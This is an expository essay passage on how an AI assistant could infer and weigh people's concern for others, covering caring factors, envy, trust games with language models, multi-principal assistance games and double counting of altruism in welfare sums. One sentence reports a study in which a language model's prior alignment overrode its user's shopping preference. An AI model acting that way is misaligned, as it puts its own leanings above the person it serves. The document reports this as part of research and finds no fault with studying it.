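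Assumptions can narrow the range. If nobody enjoys being ahead or being behind, these ratios put C between 1/3 and 0.6. If β is also no larger than α, as Fehr and Schmidt assume, C must be at least 0.45. But in experiments with people, Stanley and colleagues found a stronger aversion to being ahead than to being behind. An assistant that relied on Fehr and Schmidt's assumption would rule out the second person in the table, who may be the more typical of the two.

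Stanley and colleagues do estimate altruism, envy and guilt separately. Their basic formula raises payoffs, and the gaps between them, to a power. If the power is 1, the weights reduce to the same two ratios. With any other power, the gap between two people's payoffs affects utility differently from the payoffs themselves, which makes it possible to separate the motives statistically. They compared 526 formulas, a much wider search than usual, before choosing one with seven parameters. The separation still depends on the formula having the right shape, and an error too small to matter for predicting choices could shift weight from altruism to envy.

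Russell's observation that people envy what they can see suggests another kind of evidence. Robbie could compare what Alice would give up for Bob to have a new house with what she would give up to relieve a pain of his that nobody else knows about. If she envied only visible things, envy wouldn't affect the second choice, and Robbie could infer her caring factor from it. The affectionate, envious Alice would give up to 0.6 units of her own private comfort for each unit of Bob's, while the other Alice would give up at most 1/3 of a unit. Robbie would have to assume that her affection is equally strong in both cases.

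If no such test is available, collecting more data on choices would not solve the problem. By Russell's standard, two people's preferences differ only if the difference could show up in some choice. The two Alices therefore have the same preferences, and an instruction to remove one Alice's envy has no definite meaning. Someone who wants to discount envy has to accept evidence other than choices, such as what people say about their feelings.

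### Other reasons for giving

So far Bob has given only out of concern for Alice, but real people have other reasons to give. One is warm glow, the pleasure of giving. Suppose Bob doesn't care about Alice at all, but each unit he gives her brings him pleasure worth 1/80 of a unit of well-being. In the running example, he would stop when losing the next unit would lower his well-being by 1/80, which happens when he has 80 units left. He would give 10 units, the same amount as the Bob who cares about Alice.

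The two Bobs would behave differently if somebody else helped Alice first. If she started with 40 units instead of 30, the caring Bob would give only about 3.3, because she would need less from him. The Bob who enjoys giving would still give 10. The difference also affects how Robbie should help. A transfer to Alice that Bob never hears about can satisfy the caring Bob, but it only costs the Bob who enjoys giving money.

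Bob may also expect something in return. Experimenters study this with the trust game, in which the first player sends money, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return. *Social Priors* (2026) reports a version for language models that separately asks the first player how much it expects back. After training to be prosocial, the model OLMo sent an unfamiliar person $3.40 of its $10, compared with $1.10 after antisocial training. If it sent the whole $10, it expected $12.60 back after prosocial training and $13.20 after antisocial training. The more generous version expected slightly less, so expectations cannot explain why it sent more. But both versions expected more than $10 back, so a selfish player who didn't mind the risk would have sent everything. A transfer in this game is therefore poor evidence of caring unless the experimenter also knows what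 the sender expects.

Reputation and social pressure create similar problems. Bob may give because their parents are watching, because he thinks a decent brother should, or because he wants to think of himself as generous. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) notes that researchers often attribute gifts in dictator games, where the recipient can't retaliate, to altruism, fairness norms or concern for self-image. It also reports that reasoning models, like people, gave more when the experimenters induced sadness. If Robbie first observes Bob during a bad week, its estimate of how much he cares may be too high for the rest of the year.

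How can an observer separate these motives? Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, propose four kinds of experiment for AI agents that appear to sacrifice their own rewards for one another. The same designs would work for Bob:

- Change whether Alice will find out who helped her. If Bob gives less when she won't, he was partly after gratitude or a returned favour.
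- Let him give something that she could not use to repay him, such as an afternoon of doing what she enjoys.
- Replace her with someone equally able to return the favour. If Bob now gives less, Alice herself matters to him. If he gives the same amount, nothing follows, because he may care about both.
- Change how able she is to repay him. If his gift stays the same, repayment probably wasn't the reason for it.

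Each test depends on an assumption. The first, for instance, assumes that Bob cares about Alice equally whether or not she knows who helped. Perrault and Wilder therefore recommend combining several tests with different assumptions. An assistant that manages Bob's money can't easily run any of them. It would have to wait for circumstances to vary on their own or ask him hypothetical questions, which people may answer more generously than they act.

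Random mistakes are easier to handle than false beliefs because they average out over many choices, while the effect of a false belief may not. Suppose Bob gives up one unit because he thinks it will bring Alice three, when it will bring her only one. The gift shows only that his caring factor is at least 1/3. If Robbie uses the actual gain rather than the expected gain, it will conclude that Bob cares about Alice at least as much as he cares about himself.

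Even behavior that looks generous over many rounds may have nothing to do with generosity. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes games in which language models' inferred altruism was close to zero, yet their partners earned substantial amounts because the strategies that raised a model's own payoff also protected its partner's. The models also earned more for themselves than their answers in a separate preference test had predicted, so their stated preferences were a poor guide to what they did when they had something to gain.

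### Experiments with drivers and language models

Engineers have used estimates of this kind to predict human behaviour, which is an easier task than finding out what motivates it. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, wanted self-driving cars to anticipate whether another driver would make room. They borrowed a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which represents a person's concern for others as an angle, φ:

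utility = cos(φ)·(reward to self) + sin(φ)·(reward to other)

The caring factor is tan(φ), the weight the driver gives the other person divided by the weight they give themselves. When φ is 0°, the driver is selfish. At 45° the driver weighs both people equally, and at −45° the driver wants to get ahead of the other person. A caring factor of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of about 27°.

The system learned from recorded traffic what drivers generally want, such as progress and comfortable braking. It then predicted how a driver would move at each possible angle and chose the angle whose prediction best matched what the driver did. Schwarting and colleagues tested it on 92 merges on a Los Angeles highway. Their baseline was a model in which drivers treat other cars as moving obstacles. Compared with that baseline, a model of selfish drivers who respond to one another reduced the error in predicted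 positions by 5%, giving each driver the best fixed angle reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle continuously reduced it by 25%.

In one merge, the driver already in the lane appeared selfish at two seconds and cooperative at five, when the car dropped back to leave a gap. The estimate returned to selfish once the other car had merged. An estimate that changes this quickly is useful for deciding when to merge, but it doesn't seem to measure a lasting concern for others. The driver may have dropped back to avoid a collision. In simulations, where the true angle was known, the estimates were accurate only while the cars strongly affected each other. By the same reasoning, an assistant would learn little about Bob's concern for Alice from his many decisions that hardly affect her.

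Early work with language models used simpler motives. In *Social Contract AI*, Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023) had an assistant infer a policy from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and both get nothing if the other rejects it. The users were copies of GPT-4 instructed to be selfish or altruistic. The selfish users offered nothing and the altruistic ones everything. After each round, a language model reviewed the interactions and rewrote the assistant's policy in words. Across 20 simulations for each setting, the assistant's offers closely matched the users' after one revision.

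When 80% of the users were selfish and 20% were altruistic, about 80% of the simulations produced a selfish assistant and 20% an altruistic one. The proportions matched overall, but each assistant adopted one policy for a group that contained both kinds of people. The assistant learned more slowly when altruistic users were rude.

The most informative test replaced dollars with grams of medicine. An assistant that had learned to be selfish with money made offers of medicine that depended heavily on its starting policy, which the researchers had set to altruistic. The lesson "be selfish" had not carried over to an unfamiliar good. It is not obvious that it should, because someone who keeps every dollar may still share medicine with a sick stranger. The study was small and used a model that developers have long since replaced, but it still raises the question of whether Bob's gifts of money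 show how much of his time he would give Alice, or whether he would give her a kidney.

More recent experiments use more varied choices and more realistic motives. Stanley and colleagues had 83 people watch four computer characters choose between payoffs and then predict what each would do next. An option that gave the chooser 4 more points and the other player 2 more was accepted by three of the characters: one who cared equally about both players, one who was selfish and one who was competitive. An option that left the chooser with 2 fewer points and the other player with 4 more attracted the first character, but also a masochistic one, who wanted to lose points and was indifferent to the other player. Even an obvious sacrifice can therefore have a motive other than kindness. A model that updates graded beliefs about others' motives fitted people's predictions better than models that sort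 others into types.

In a second experiment, people played each other. Most participants gave reliably positive weight to a stranger's payoff but weighted their own about nine times as heavily, which corresponds to a caring factor of about 0.11. That would be a reasonable starting estimate of Bob's concern for a stranger, but a bad one for his sister.

A model with enough adjustable parts can also match people's choices without capturing their motives. *General Social Agents* (2025) compares human choices in six dictator games with those of two kinds of AI agents. One kind has adjustable levels of self-interest, concern for efficiency and aversion to inequality, while the other has adjustable traits that are irrelevant to sharing, such as an interest in taxidermy. If the irrelevant traits fitted the choices equally well, a good fit would be no evidence that the social motives were real.

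### When several people teach the same machine

An assistance game with a single principal rewards honesty because the human and the robot share a payoff. This is no longer true when the robot serves several people and maximises the sum of their payoffs, relying on what each person says the options are worth to them.

| Option | Worth to Bob | Worth to Alice | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
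| Y | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

If both are honest, the robot chooses Y. If Bob claims that X is worth 1 to him and Y is worth nothing, the sums become 1.1 for X and 0.9 for Y, and the robot chooses X. Bob gains 0.2 and Alice loses 0.8.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the problem is general by applying a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to robots that learn from several people's demonstrations. If the demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does later, a deterministic rule can make honesty everyone's best strategy only if it limits the possible outcomes to two or lets one person decide.

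One way to reduce the incentive to mislead a robot is to make people give up reward when they do it. In one version of a bandit game, which is named after slot machines, people choose among several options, called arms, and each person knows what each arm is worth to them. They collect the rewards from the arms they pull, while the robot sees which arms they pull but not what they receive. The robot then chooses an arm on behalf of the group.

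Suppose three people each pull one arm, and the robot then picks the most popular, breaking ties at random. The three arms are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to Bob. Alice pulls the second and Carol the third. If Bob honestly pulls his favourite, there is a three-way tie, and the robot's choice is worth 1/3 to him on average. If he pulls the second arm, it wins, and the robot's choice is worth 0.4. In an ordinary vote, this gain of about 0.07 would make dishonesty the better strategy. Here Bob also loses 0.2, because his own pull is worth 0.4 instead of 0.6, so honesty is better if the robot acts once. If the robot will repeat its choice ten times, the gain from misleading it rises to 0.67, which outweighs the loss. Fickinger and colleagues prove that mostly dishonest strategies do worse than honest ones if the demonstration phase is long enough.

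The reward Bob would lose deters him from pulling an arm that isn't his favourite, but his choice doesn't reveal how strongly he prefers the one he pulls. Someone with a slight preference for an arm and someone who desperately needs it will both pull it every time. Suppose Bob and Carol value X at 0.6 and Y at 0.4, while Alice values X at 0 and Y at 1. If everyone is honest, two of the three pull X, although Y has the higher total value, 1.8 against 1.2. A robot that follows the majority will choose the wrong arm in every round. Fickinger and colleagues design a second procedure that encourages people to reveal their whole ranking of the arms, but a ranking still doesn't show how strong their preferences are.

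Caring about others can also discourage dishonesty. In the example with two options, if Bob's caring factor for Alice is C, misleading the robot changes his total utility by 0.2 − 0.8·C, so he gains only if C is below 0.25. If everyone cared about others as much as themselves, they would all want the option with the highest sum, and nobody would have a reason to mislead the robot.

If a robot adds up total utilities, as Robbie does, a caring person has reason to be honest about caring only when it is mutual. Bob, with a caring factor of 0.5, wants to keep 80 of the 120 units, but Robbie leaves him with 48. He could get his 80 by pretending to dislike his sister, with a caring factor of −0.5. Even a caring factor of 1 wouldn't make him honest if Alice remained selfish, because he would want an equal split and Robbie would give her 80. If both caring factors were 1, they would both want an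 equal split and Robbie would choose it. A robot that takes more from people whose affection is one-sided gives them a reason to hide it. If they do, its estimates of caring factors will be too low.

### What does "better" mean in preference data?

Developers of language models collect human judgments on a very large scale, usually for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, a rater compares two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better, and developers then train a reward model to predict the marks. A single mark doesn't record whether the rater meant "better for me" or "better overall".

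Bob's intrinsic well-being is higher in the original division, where he has 90 units and Alice has 30, but his total utility is higher in the one he would choose himself, where he has 80 and she has 40. He therefore picks the original if he marks what is better for him, and the other if he marks what is better overall. A reward model trained on an equal mixture of the two kinds of answer would treat the divisions as equally good, which is wrong on either reading.

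Some developers collect separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. These ratings partly distinguish a user's interests from other people's, but they don't measure how the user would weigh one against the other. The raters usually aren't the assistant's eventual users, so their preference for a generous answer may reflect their own values or the developer's instructions.

A better approach would be to ask the principal, Bob, which of two options is better for him and which he would choose. Differences between his answers would show where his concern for other people changes his decisions. They would not separate his affection from his envy, since both affect only the second answer. Bob might also find it hard to ignore Alice when answering the first question.

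An assistant still has to act when it doesn't know how much a person cares about others. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a principal can't specify preferences in advance for every decision an assistant will meet, and finds that models' own preferences change with how options are presented. Fränken and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to make fair offers unless prompted otherwise. In a review of earlier experiments, *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an online shopping task in which a model's prior alignment could override its user's preference.

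If Bob's assistant is generous to Alice, it may have learned that he loves her, or it may be generous on everyone's behalf. Bob could find out which by giving the same assistant the records of an imaginary man who has never given his sister anything, and seeing whether it still gives the sister a gift.

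## When does adding up altruistic utilities count someone twice?

Once an assistant has estimated how much people care about one another, it needs a rule for using the estimates. Under Russell's rule of adding up everyone's total utility, person j's well-being has a weight of

1 + Σ C_ij, summing over every other person i,

where C_ij is i's caring factor for j. A woman whose three brothers each have a caring factor of 0.4 for her has a weight of 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2. Critics call this double counting, although she actually enters the sum four times, three of them at a reduced rate.

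The extra weight doesn't change the ranking of outcomes if everyone has the same amount of it. If three siblings each have a caring factor of 0.5 for the other two, each has a weight of 2. The sum of their total utilities is then twice the sum of their well-being, so both sums rank outcomes the same way. Weights can be equal even when the affection isn't mutual. If Alice cares only about Bob, Bob only about Carol and Carol only about Alice, each by 0.5, all three have a weight of 1.5.

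Now suppose that Bob and Carol each have a caring factor of 0.5 for Alice, and nobody cares about anyone else. Alice's weight is 2, while Bob and Carol have a weight of 1 each. Robbie has 100 units of money to divide, and well-being is again the logarithm of what a person has. Giving someone an extra unit adds their weight divided by their holdings to the total. The best division makes this ratio the same for everyone, so the shares are proportional to the weights. Alice gets 50 and the others get 25 each, whereas with equal weights everyone would get a third. Bob and Carol would both prefer the equal split, even with their affection for Alice included.

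Very weak feelings can have the same effect if enough people share them. In a country of ten million where everyone has a caring factor of one in a million for everyone else, each person's weight is about 11, so the ranking doesn't change. If the ten million instead care this much only about one singer, her weight is about 11 and everybody else's is 1, even though no fan would give up one unit of well-being unless the singer gained a million units.

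People whom nobody cares about lose the most when altruistic utilities are added up. Suppose Robbie has one dose of a medicine and two sick children. One is an orphan, who would gain 2 units of well-being from it. The other would gain only 1, but has two parents with a caring factor of 1 each, so this child's well-being has a weight of 3 in the sum. Giving the dose to the orphan adds 2 to the sum, while giving it to the other child adds 3.

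Counting parents' concern for their children need not favor the children over the parents, because the parents' own parents cared about them too. Eden (2024), in *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*, asks whether this concern should make policymakers give more weight to the future. Suppose there are two generations of equal size, the planner values them equally, and parents have a caring factor of 0.5 for their children. The children then have a weight of 1.5 and the parents a weight of 1. If the planner also includes the grandparents, who cared about the parents just as much, the grandparents have a weight of 1 and both later generations have a weight of 1.5. Eden proves that altruism has no effect on the planner's ranking if population growth is constant and the planner gives enough weight to later generations. With realistic population growth, the remaining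 effect is negligible.

The planner has to count the preferences of people who have died, which some readers will object to. Eden's result also assumes that everyone in a generation consumes the same amount and has the same number of children. It therefore doesn't cover the case of the orphan, who belongs to the same generation as the child with two parents.

### The extra 12 units

In the running example, only Bob cares about the other person. He would give Alice 10 of his 90 units, but Robbie moves 42 from Bob to Alice. An impartial planner who added up their well-being and ignored their feelings about each other would move 30, which splits the money equally.

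| What the assistant maximises | Weight on Alice's well-being | Units moved |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's total utility | 0.5 | 10 |
| The sum of well-being | 1 | 30 |
| The sum of total utilities | 1.5 | 42 |

Robbie gives Alice a weight of 1.5, which is the sum of the other two weights. The impartial planner's weight of 1 already gives Alice the same weight as Bob gets, and Robbie adds another 0.5 for Bob's fondness for her.

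Moving the last 12 units lowers Bob's well-being by 0.223 and raises Alice's by 0.182, so their combined well-being falls by 0.041. Robbie still moves them because Bob cares about Alice, so it counts half of her gain, 0.091, a second time as a benefit to him, which makes the total positive. Bob opposes the transfer because his total utility falls by 0.132 even with that benefit.

### An assistant with a concern of its own

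An assistant can also give someone extra weight when it serves only one person and adds up nobody's utilities. Suppose the designer of Bob's assistant doesn't want it to ignore everyone else. The designer tells it to maximise Bob's total utility, and gives it a concern of its own, λ (lambda), for other people's well-being. Its objective is then

U_B + λ·w_A = w_B + (C_BA + λ)·w_A

If Bob's caring factor is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, Alice's well-being has a weight of 1.1. Bob wanted her to count half as much as himself, and the designer wanted other people to count six-tenths as much as the principal, but the assistant gives Alice's well-being more weight than Bob's. It moves about 33 units, more than the impartial planner does. If it combined the designer's 0.6 with Bob's intrinsic well-being instead of his total utility, it would move 15.

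This mistake is easy to make because each number is reasonable on its own. One team might estimate C from Bob's choices while another trains the assistant to be considerate, and neither would notice the double counting. A designer might add λ to protect other people from selfish principals, but the combined weight is then highest when that protection is least necessary. If Bob were selfish, his assistant would give Alice a weight of only 0.6, but if he had a caring factor of 0.9, it would give her 1.5. If the designer only wanted to guarantee her a weight of 0.6, adding 0.1 to Bob's own 0.5 would have been enough.

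*The Two Genie Game* models the assistant's weights on harm separately from the users' altruism. The harm-minimising assistant uses its own weights on different kinds of harm to score possible actions, while the users' altruism is included in their own utilities and in the measure of the community's welfare.

The same sum appears in economists' models of long-term policy. In Eden's two-generation example, a planner who serves today's parents and also values the next generation directly gives the children a weight of β + 1/(1 + ρ), where β is the parents' caring factor and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the next generation's utility. Including the grandparents restored the balance, because they cared about the parents. Bob's assistant has no equivalent of the grandparents, since it has only one principal and nobody else's affection for Bob enters its objective.

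### Utilities that contain each other

In *Perfect and total altruism across the generations*, Fels and Zeckhauser (2008) point out that if the other person is altruistic too, a model like Russell's leaves out what that person gains from their own altruism. Their alternative, total altruism, uses the other person's total utility, so each person's utility depends on the other's. If a is Alice's caring factor and b is Bob's, both utilities are then 1/(1 − ab) times as large as in Russell's version.

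This factor comes from feedback between the two people's utilities. When Alice has a good day, Bob is pleased, Alice is pleased that he is pleased, and so on. Each round trip multiplies the effect by ab, and the series 1 + ab + (ab)² + … adds up to 1/(1 − ab) as long as ab is below 1. A participant in the online discussion *Taking into account another’s preferences* compares it to reflections in a pair of mirrors. The feedback makes each person's utility a third larger if both caring factors are 0.5, about five times as large if they are 0.9, and about fifty times as large if they are 0.99.

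The echo changes Robbie's choices if Robbie also serves a third person, but not if it serves only Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice and Bob care about each other equally, and Carol has no ties to either of them. In the sum of total utilities, Alice and Bob each have a weight of 1 + a in Russell's version and 1/(1 − a) in the version with the echo, while Carol's weight is 1 in both. The table shows how Robbie would divide 100 units, again with logarithmic well-being.

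| Alice's and Bob's caring factors | Alice / Bob / Carol, Russell's version | Alice / Bob / Carol, with the echo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 | 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 |
| 0.5 | 37.5 / 37.5 / 25 | 40 / 40 / 20 |
| 0.9 | 39.6 / 39.6 / 20.8 | 47.6 / 47.6 / 4.8 |
| 0.99 | 40 / 40 / 20.1 | 49.8 / 49.8 / 0.5 |

As ab approaches 1, Carol's share shrinks towards zero, though her own needs haven't changed. Small errors in the estimates also have large effects. If Robbie's estimate of both caring factors rises from 0.98 to 0.99, the couple's weights double from 50 to 100, and no method of learning caring factors from behaviour is nearly that precise. Once ab reaches 1, the echo grows without limit and the formula breaks down. Whether the formula works depends only on the product, so one person can be extremely devoted if the other cares little enough in return. With factors of 50 and 0.01,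 ab is 0.5 and the equations work, although the devoted person then cares about little except the other's wishes.

Another participant in the discussion defends the echo by arguing that happiness is better when people share it. If U measures felt happiness, that may be true, and a psychologist could test whether affection makes couples a third happier or five times happier. If U only represents preferences, the size of the factor has no meaning for Alice and Bob because it changes none of their choices, but Carol would still lose most of her share because of it. Russell's version is safer here because each person can add at most their own caring factor to someone else's weight.

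### Counting the benefit but not the bill

Double counting became a practical issue in economics because governments use surveys to decide whether public projects are worth their cost. In contingent valuation, a researcher asks people how much they would pay for something that has no market price, such as cleaner air. Many people would pay for other people's benefit as well as their own. Milgrom (1993) argued in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* for leaving out the amount they would pay for others' benefit.

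Suppose a project would bring Bob benefits worth 10 to him, but he would have to pay 12 for it. His friend Ann has a caring factor of 0.5 for him, meaning she values his gains and losses half as much as her own, so his benefit of 10 is worth 5 to her. An analyst who adds her 5 to his 10 gets a total benefit of 15, which exceeds the cost of 12, and approves the project. Bob is then worse off by 2, and Ann is worse off by 1 because she cares about his loss.

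The analyst counted Ann's sympathy for Bob's benefit but not for his bill. Including both makes her entry 0.5 × (10 − 12) = −1 and the total −3. Ann can't make the project worthwhile by contributing, either. Bob needs at least 2 from her to avoid a loss, and if she paid 2, he would only be back where he started.

Robbie wouldn't make this mistake, because a sum of total utilities applies Bob's weight of 1.5 to his costs as well as his benefits. The project therefore scores 1.5 × (−2) = −3. Consistently adding up total utilities can shift money towards people whom others love, but it can't favour a plan that makes everyone worse off, because the sum falls when every utility falls.

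Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, tells a similar story about a woman and a man who live together and are considering a larger apartment, with a study that only she would use and a lounge that only he would use. Each room is worth $100 a month to the person who would use it and $50 to the other, and the extra rent is $250. When an analyst asks what each would pay for the apartment, both say $150. The total of $300 is more than the extra rent, so the analyst recommends the apartment. They split the rent, and each pays $125 for a room worth $100. Each loses $25 directly and another $12.50 out of sympathy for the other.

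The analyst could have got the right answer by asking each of them what they would pay if the other paid the same. Both would say $100, and the analyst would correctly reject the apartment at any extra rent above $200. Bergstrom also describes the economist Johansson's suggestion to ask what people would pay if everyone else had to pay exactly what the project was worth to themselves. Other people would then be no better or worse off, so sympathy for them would not affect the answers. An assistant that asks Bob what a new apartment for Alice is worth to him should likewise tell him who will pay for it.

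The amounts involved can be large. Bergstrom discusses a survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest in Greensboro, North Carolina, in which people were willing on average to pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as for themselves alone.

### Caring about Bob or about his safety

Ann's sympathy did not help the project because she cared about Bob's money as much as his benefits. Her altruism is non-paternalistic, meaning she accepts his view of how much money a benefit is worth. A paternalistic altruist cares about a particular part of another person's life, such as their health, whether or not that person gives it the same priority.

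Bergstrom proves that sympathy largely cancels out when altruism is non-paternalistic. If a project's total private value to people exceeds its cost, one can charge each person a little less than it is privately worth to them. Everyone then gains privately, and anyone who cares about the others is also pleased by their gains. One can therefore tell that the project could benefit everyone without measuring sympathy.

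The reverse does not always hold. At the start of the running example, Bob would be glad to give Alice 10 units and she would be glad to have them. Suppose someone offers a package of that gift and a machine that burns one more unit of Bob's money. Bob and Alice both prefer the package to the starting point, although the machine is pure waste. Bergstrom therefore considers starting points where no transfer of money alone would please everyone. From there, under standard technical assumptions, if people's private benefits from a small increase in a public good add up to less than the increase costs, no increase in that good can make everyone better off, however much they care about one another. Sympathy still matters in deciding who should have what, as in the case of Bob and Alice.

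Paternalistic altruism differs in that Ann can value Bob's safety and his money at different rates. Suppose a safety device for Bob's car is worth 10 to him, and Ann values each unit of that benefit at 0.5 and each unit of his money at m. Bob will pay up to 10. If he pays 10, Ann gains 5 from his safety but loses 10m because he has less to spend, so she will add up to 5 − 10m. The device can therefore cost at most 15 − 10m without leaving one of them worse off.

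| What Ann cares about | m | Highest acceptable cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only Bob's safety | 0 | 15 |
| Mostly his safety | 0.2 | 13 |
| Both, in the proportions he would choose | 0.5 | 10 |
| Mostly his money | 0.7 | 8 |

If Ann cares only about Bob's safety, the analyst who counted all of her 5 was right. For example, if Bob pays 9 and Ann pays 3 for a device costing 12, he is better off by 1 and she is better off by 2. Jones-Lee (1991), in *Altruism and the Value of Other People's Safety*, proved that analysts should count people's willingness to pay for others' safety in full if and only if safety is the only part of those others' lives that they care about. Jones-Lee (1992), in *Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life*, extended the analysis to more kinds and degrees of altruism.

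Governments apply these results to the value of a statistical life, which is what people would pay for a small reduction in the risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. In *The Value of Human Life*, Brady (2008) describes a survey in which people would pay about $1,590 to reduce their chance of dying by 0.05 percentage points, which implies a value of about $3.2 million. Agencies usually base the figure on what people would pay for their own safety. Brady thinks this makes it too low, because it overlooks altruism focused on safety, and cites Jones-Lee's suggestion of an increase of 10% to 40%. That would raise the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure at the time from $6.1 million to between $6.7 million and $8.5 million. But according to *Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life*, ignoring altruism makes the official figure too high if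 people care more about others' wealth than about their safety, as in the last row of the table.

Some evidence suggests that people are paternalistic about health. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, cites an experiment by Jacobsson and colleagues in which people preferred giving others a health treatment to giving them cash. A single caring factor can't represent someone with that preference. If Bob would pay for Alice's dentist but not for her holiday, an assistant needs to know what he cares about in her life as well as how much.

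Counting paternalistic concern in full can leave the person others are worried about worse off. Suppose Alice rides a motorcycle, which is worth 3 units to her even after allowing for the danger, and ten relatives would each give up half a unit to make her stop. If Robbie adds up everyone's total utility, the relatives' 5 units outweigh her 3, and Robbie stops her from riding. Mori rules this out with a condition called individual sovereignty, which requires society to rank two options as a person does when they differ only in what happens to that person. If each person's preferences about their own life are separable from their preferences about others, and society follows the usual rules of rational choice under risk, its objective must be a weighted sum of what people want for themselves. The relatives' feelings can affect Alice's weight in that sum, but they can't justify stopping her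 from riding.

Moving 30 units from Bob to Alice and moving 42 are both compatible with this theorem, because each maximises a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's own well-being. Mori then proposes a way of choosing the weights. Each person's preferences imply a ratio between any two people's weights, and society takes the geometric mean of these ratios. The method requires everyone to care at least slightly about everyone else, so suppose Alice has a caring factor of 0.1 for Bob. Bob gives her half as much weight as himself, and she gives herself ten times as much as him. The geometric mean of 0.5 and 10 is about 2.2, whereas in Russell's sum her weight would be only about 1.4 times Bob's. An advantage of Mori's method is that nobody has to put the siblings' utilities on a common scale first. With only two people, though, it gives Alice more weight for caring so little about Bob. Other people's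 preferences would dilute this effect. If eight acquaintances cared equally about the two of them, the ratio would fall to about 1.2.

### Caring as a further stake

Some economists deny that counting altruism is an error. Bergstrom reports a reply to Milgrom by Hanemann, who thinks values that come from altruism are as legitimate as those that come from any other motive. Eden cites a similar view from Debraj Ray, that people feel real pleasure when their descendants are happy and real pain when they suffer. Kimball-Stanley (2018), in *The "Relationship Premium"*, argues that when a regulation harms someone, the anguish of that person's parents may be a separate cost, which standard cost-benefit analysis leaves out. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) quotes Fehr and another economist, Gary Charness, who want welfare economics to take account of people's preferences about others, but it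 adds that some of these preferences may favour more inequality.

Suppose Alice is ill, and a treatment would raise her well-being by 4. Bob is losing sleep over her illness, and her recovery would raise his own well-being by 1. The treatment is then worth 5 in well-being, and leaving out Bob's gain would be a mistake. Suppose Robbie also knows from Bob's choices that he would give up 2 units for her recovery, 1 for his own peace of mind and 1 purely for her sake. Adding total utilities then gives 4 + 2 = 6. If Robbie lists Bob's relief separately and then adds the full 2, it gets 7, which is wrong on any view because it counts the relief twice. Whether the right answer is 5 or 6 depends on whether Bob's wish for Alice to be well, apart from anything he feels, counts as an interest of his own.

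Ray's argument supports counting what Bob feels, which is different from counting how Alice is doing. Eden notes that a father can enjoy believing his children will have good lives after his death, but what actually happens to them then can't affect his experience. Similarly, if Bob never hears about the last 12 units, they bring him no pleasure, and a false report that Alice was doing well would please him as much as a true one. Someone who thinks Bob's preference is about Alice's actual life, and that a lie wouldn't satisfy it, has to defend counting that preference even if satisfying it never affects his experience.

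Even if every stake is real, the orphan still loses the medicine to a child who needs it half as much, because that child has two loving parents. Their love is real, and Robbie makes no arithmetic mistake by counting it. But Ronald Dworkin objects that it is unfair for what a person receives to depend on how other people feel about them.

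## Should preferences about other people be left out altogether?

Dworkin would leave out every preference about what other people get, whether kind or hostile. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he calls a preference personal if it concerns one's own goods and opportunities, and external if it concerns other people's. His example is a law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant who supports the policy because it improves his own chances has a personal preference. One who supports it out of contempt for black people has an external preference. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, describes a preference without contempt that Dworkin would also leave out. A white man is glad when black people succeed but gladder when white people do, because he identifies with white people more easily.

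Dworkin thinks utilitarianism appeals to people mainly because it treats everyone's wishes as equal. If external preferences count, a person's chance of getting what they want depends both on whether others want the same scarce things and on the "respect or affection they have for him or for his way of life". That is why the orphan lost the medicine to the child with two loving parents. Under Dworkin's rule, Robbie compares a gain of 2 with a gain of 1 and gives the orphan the dose.

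Giving external preferences a small weight would not solve the problem. Chang points out that if hostile preferences count at all, they can outweigh any victim's interests when enough people share them. The same is true of affection. If Robbie counted each relative's love at a tenth of its strength, two devoted parents could no longer get the medicine for their child, but eleven devoted relatives could.

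Dworkin also thinks, on separate grounds, that a utilitarian cannot consistently treat some political convictions like other preferences. A utilitarian believes that everyone's preferences should count equally, so a Nazi who wants the preferences of Aryans to count for more holds a rival theory. Chang replies that there is no strict contradiction, because one can believe that a theory is false and still count its supporters' wishes. But a utilitarian who does this becomes partly "a political pollster", who finds out what others think is just instead of working out what is. The argument also excludes both more and less than Dworkin needs, since it would rule out egalitarian convictions that differ from utilitarianism but not a mother's love for her child, which isn't a theory about how to run a society.

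### Does exclusion undercount people?

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in 1979 that leaving out external preferences is a form of undercounting that denies equal concern to the people who hold them. Suppose Robbie can pay for either a pool or a playground. The pool is worth 3 to Carol. The playground is worth 2 to Alice's young son, and Bob, who would never use it, would give up 2 units for the boy's sake. If Robbie counts everything, the playground wins by 4 to 3. If Robbie leaves out Bob's preference, the pool wins by 3 to 2. Bob can then complain that Robbie ignored what he wanted while counting Carol's preference in full.

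Dworkin called counting external preferences a form of double counting, but later said that this phrase was "meant to summarize the argument, not to make it". Chang explains that the phrase could not make the argument, because counting Bob's preference looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided, on other grounds, that it should not count. A sum meant to measure how far a plan satisfies people's preferences should include both people who want the playground, while one meant to measure gains to people's own lives should include the boy's gain once.

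Chang is right about the label, but his criticism does not weaken Dworkin's complaint about fairness. The orphan still loses the medicine because of how other people feel. Hart's reply is more damaging because it shows that both sides can appeal to equal concern.

Chang tries to break the tie by asking what an observer with equal concern for everyone would count. He thinks such an observer would ignore any wish that favours some people over others, including family favouritism, tribal loyalty and contempt. Equal concern for everybody is not partial, but counting it does not change the ranking.

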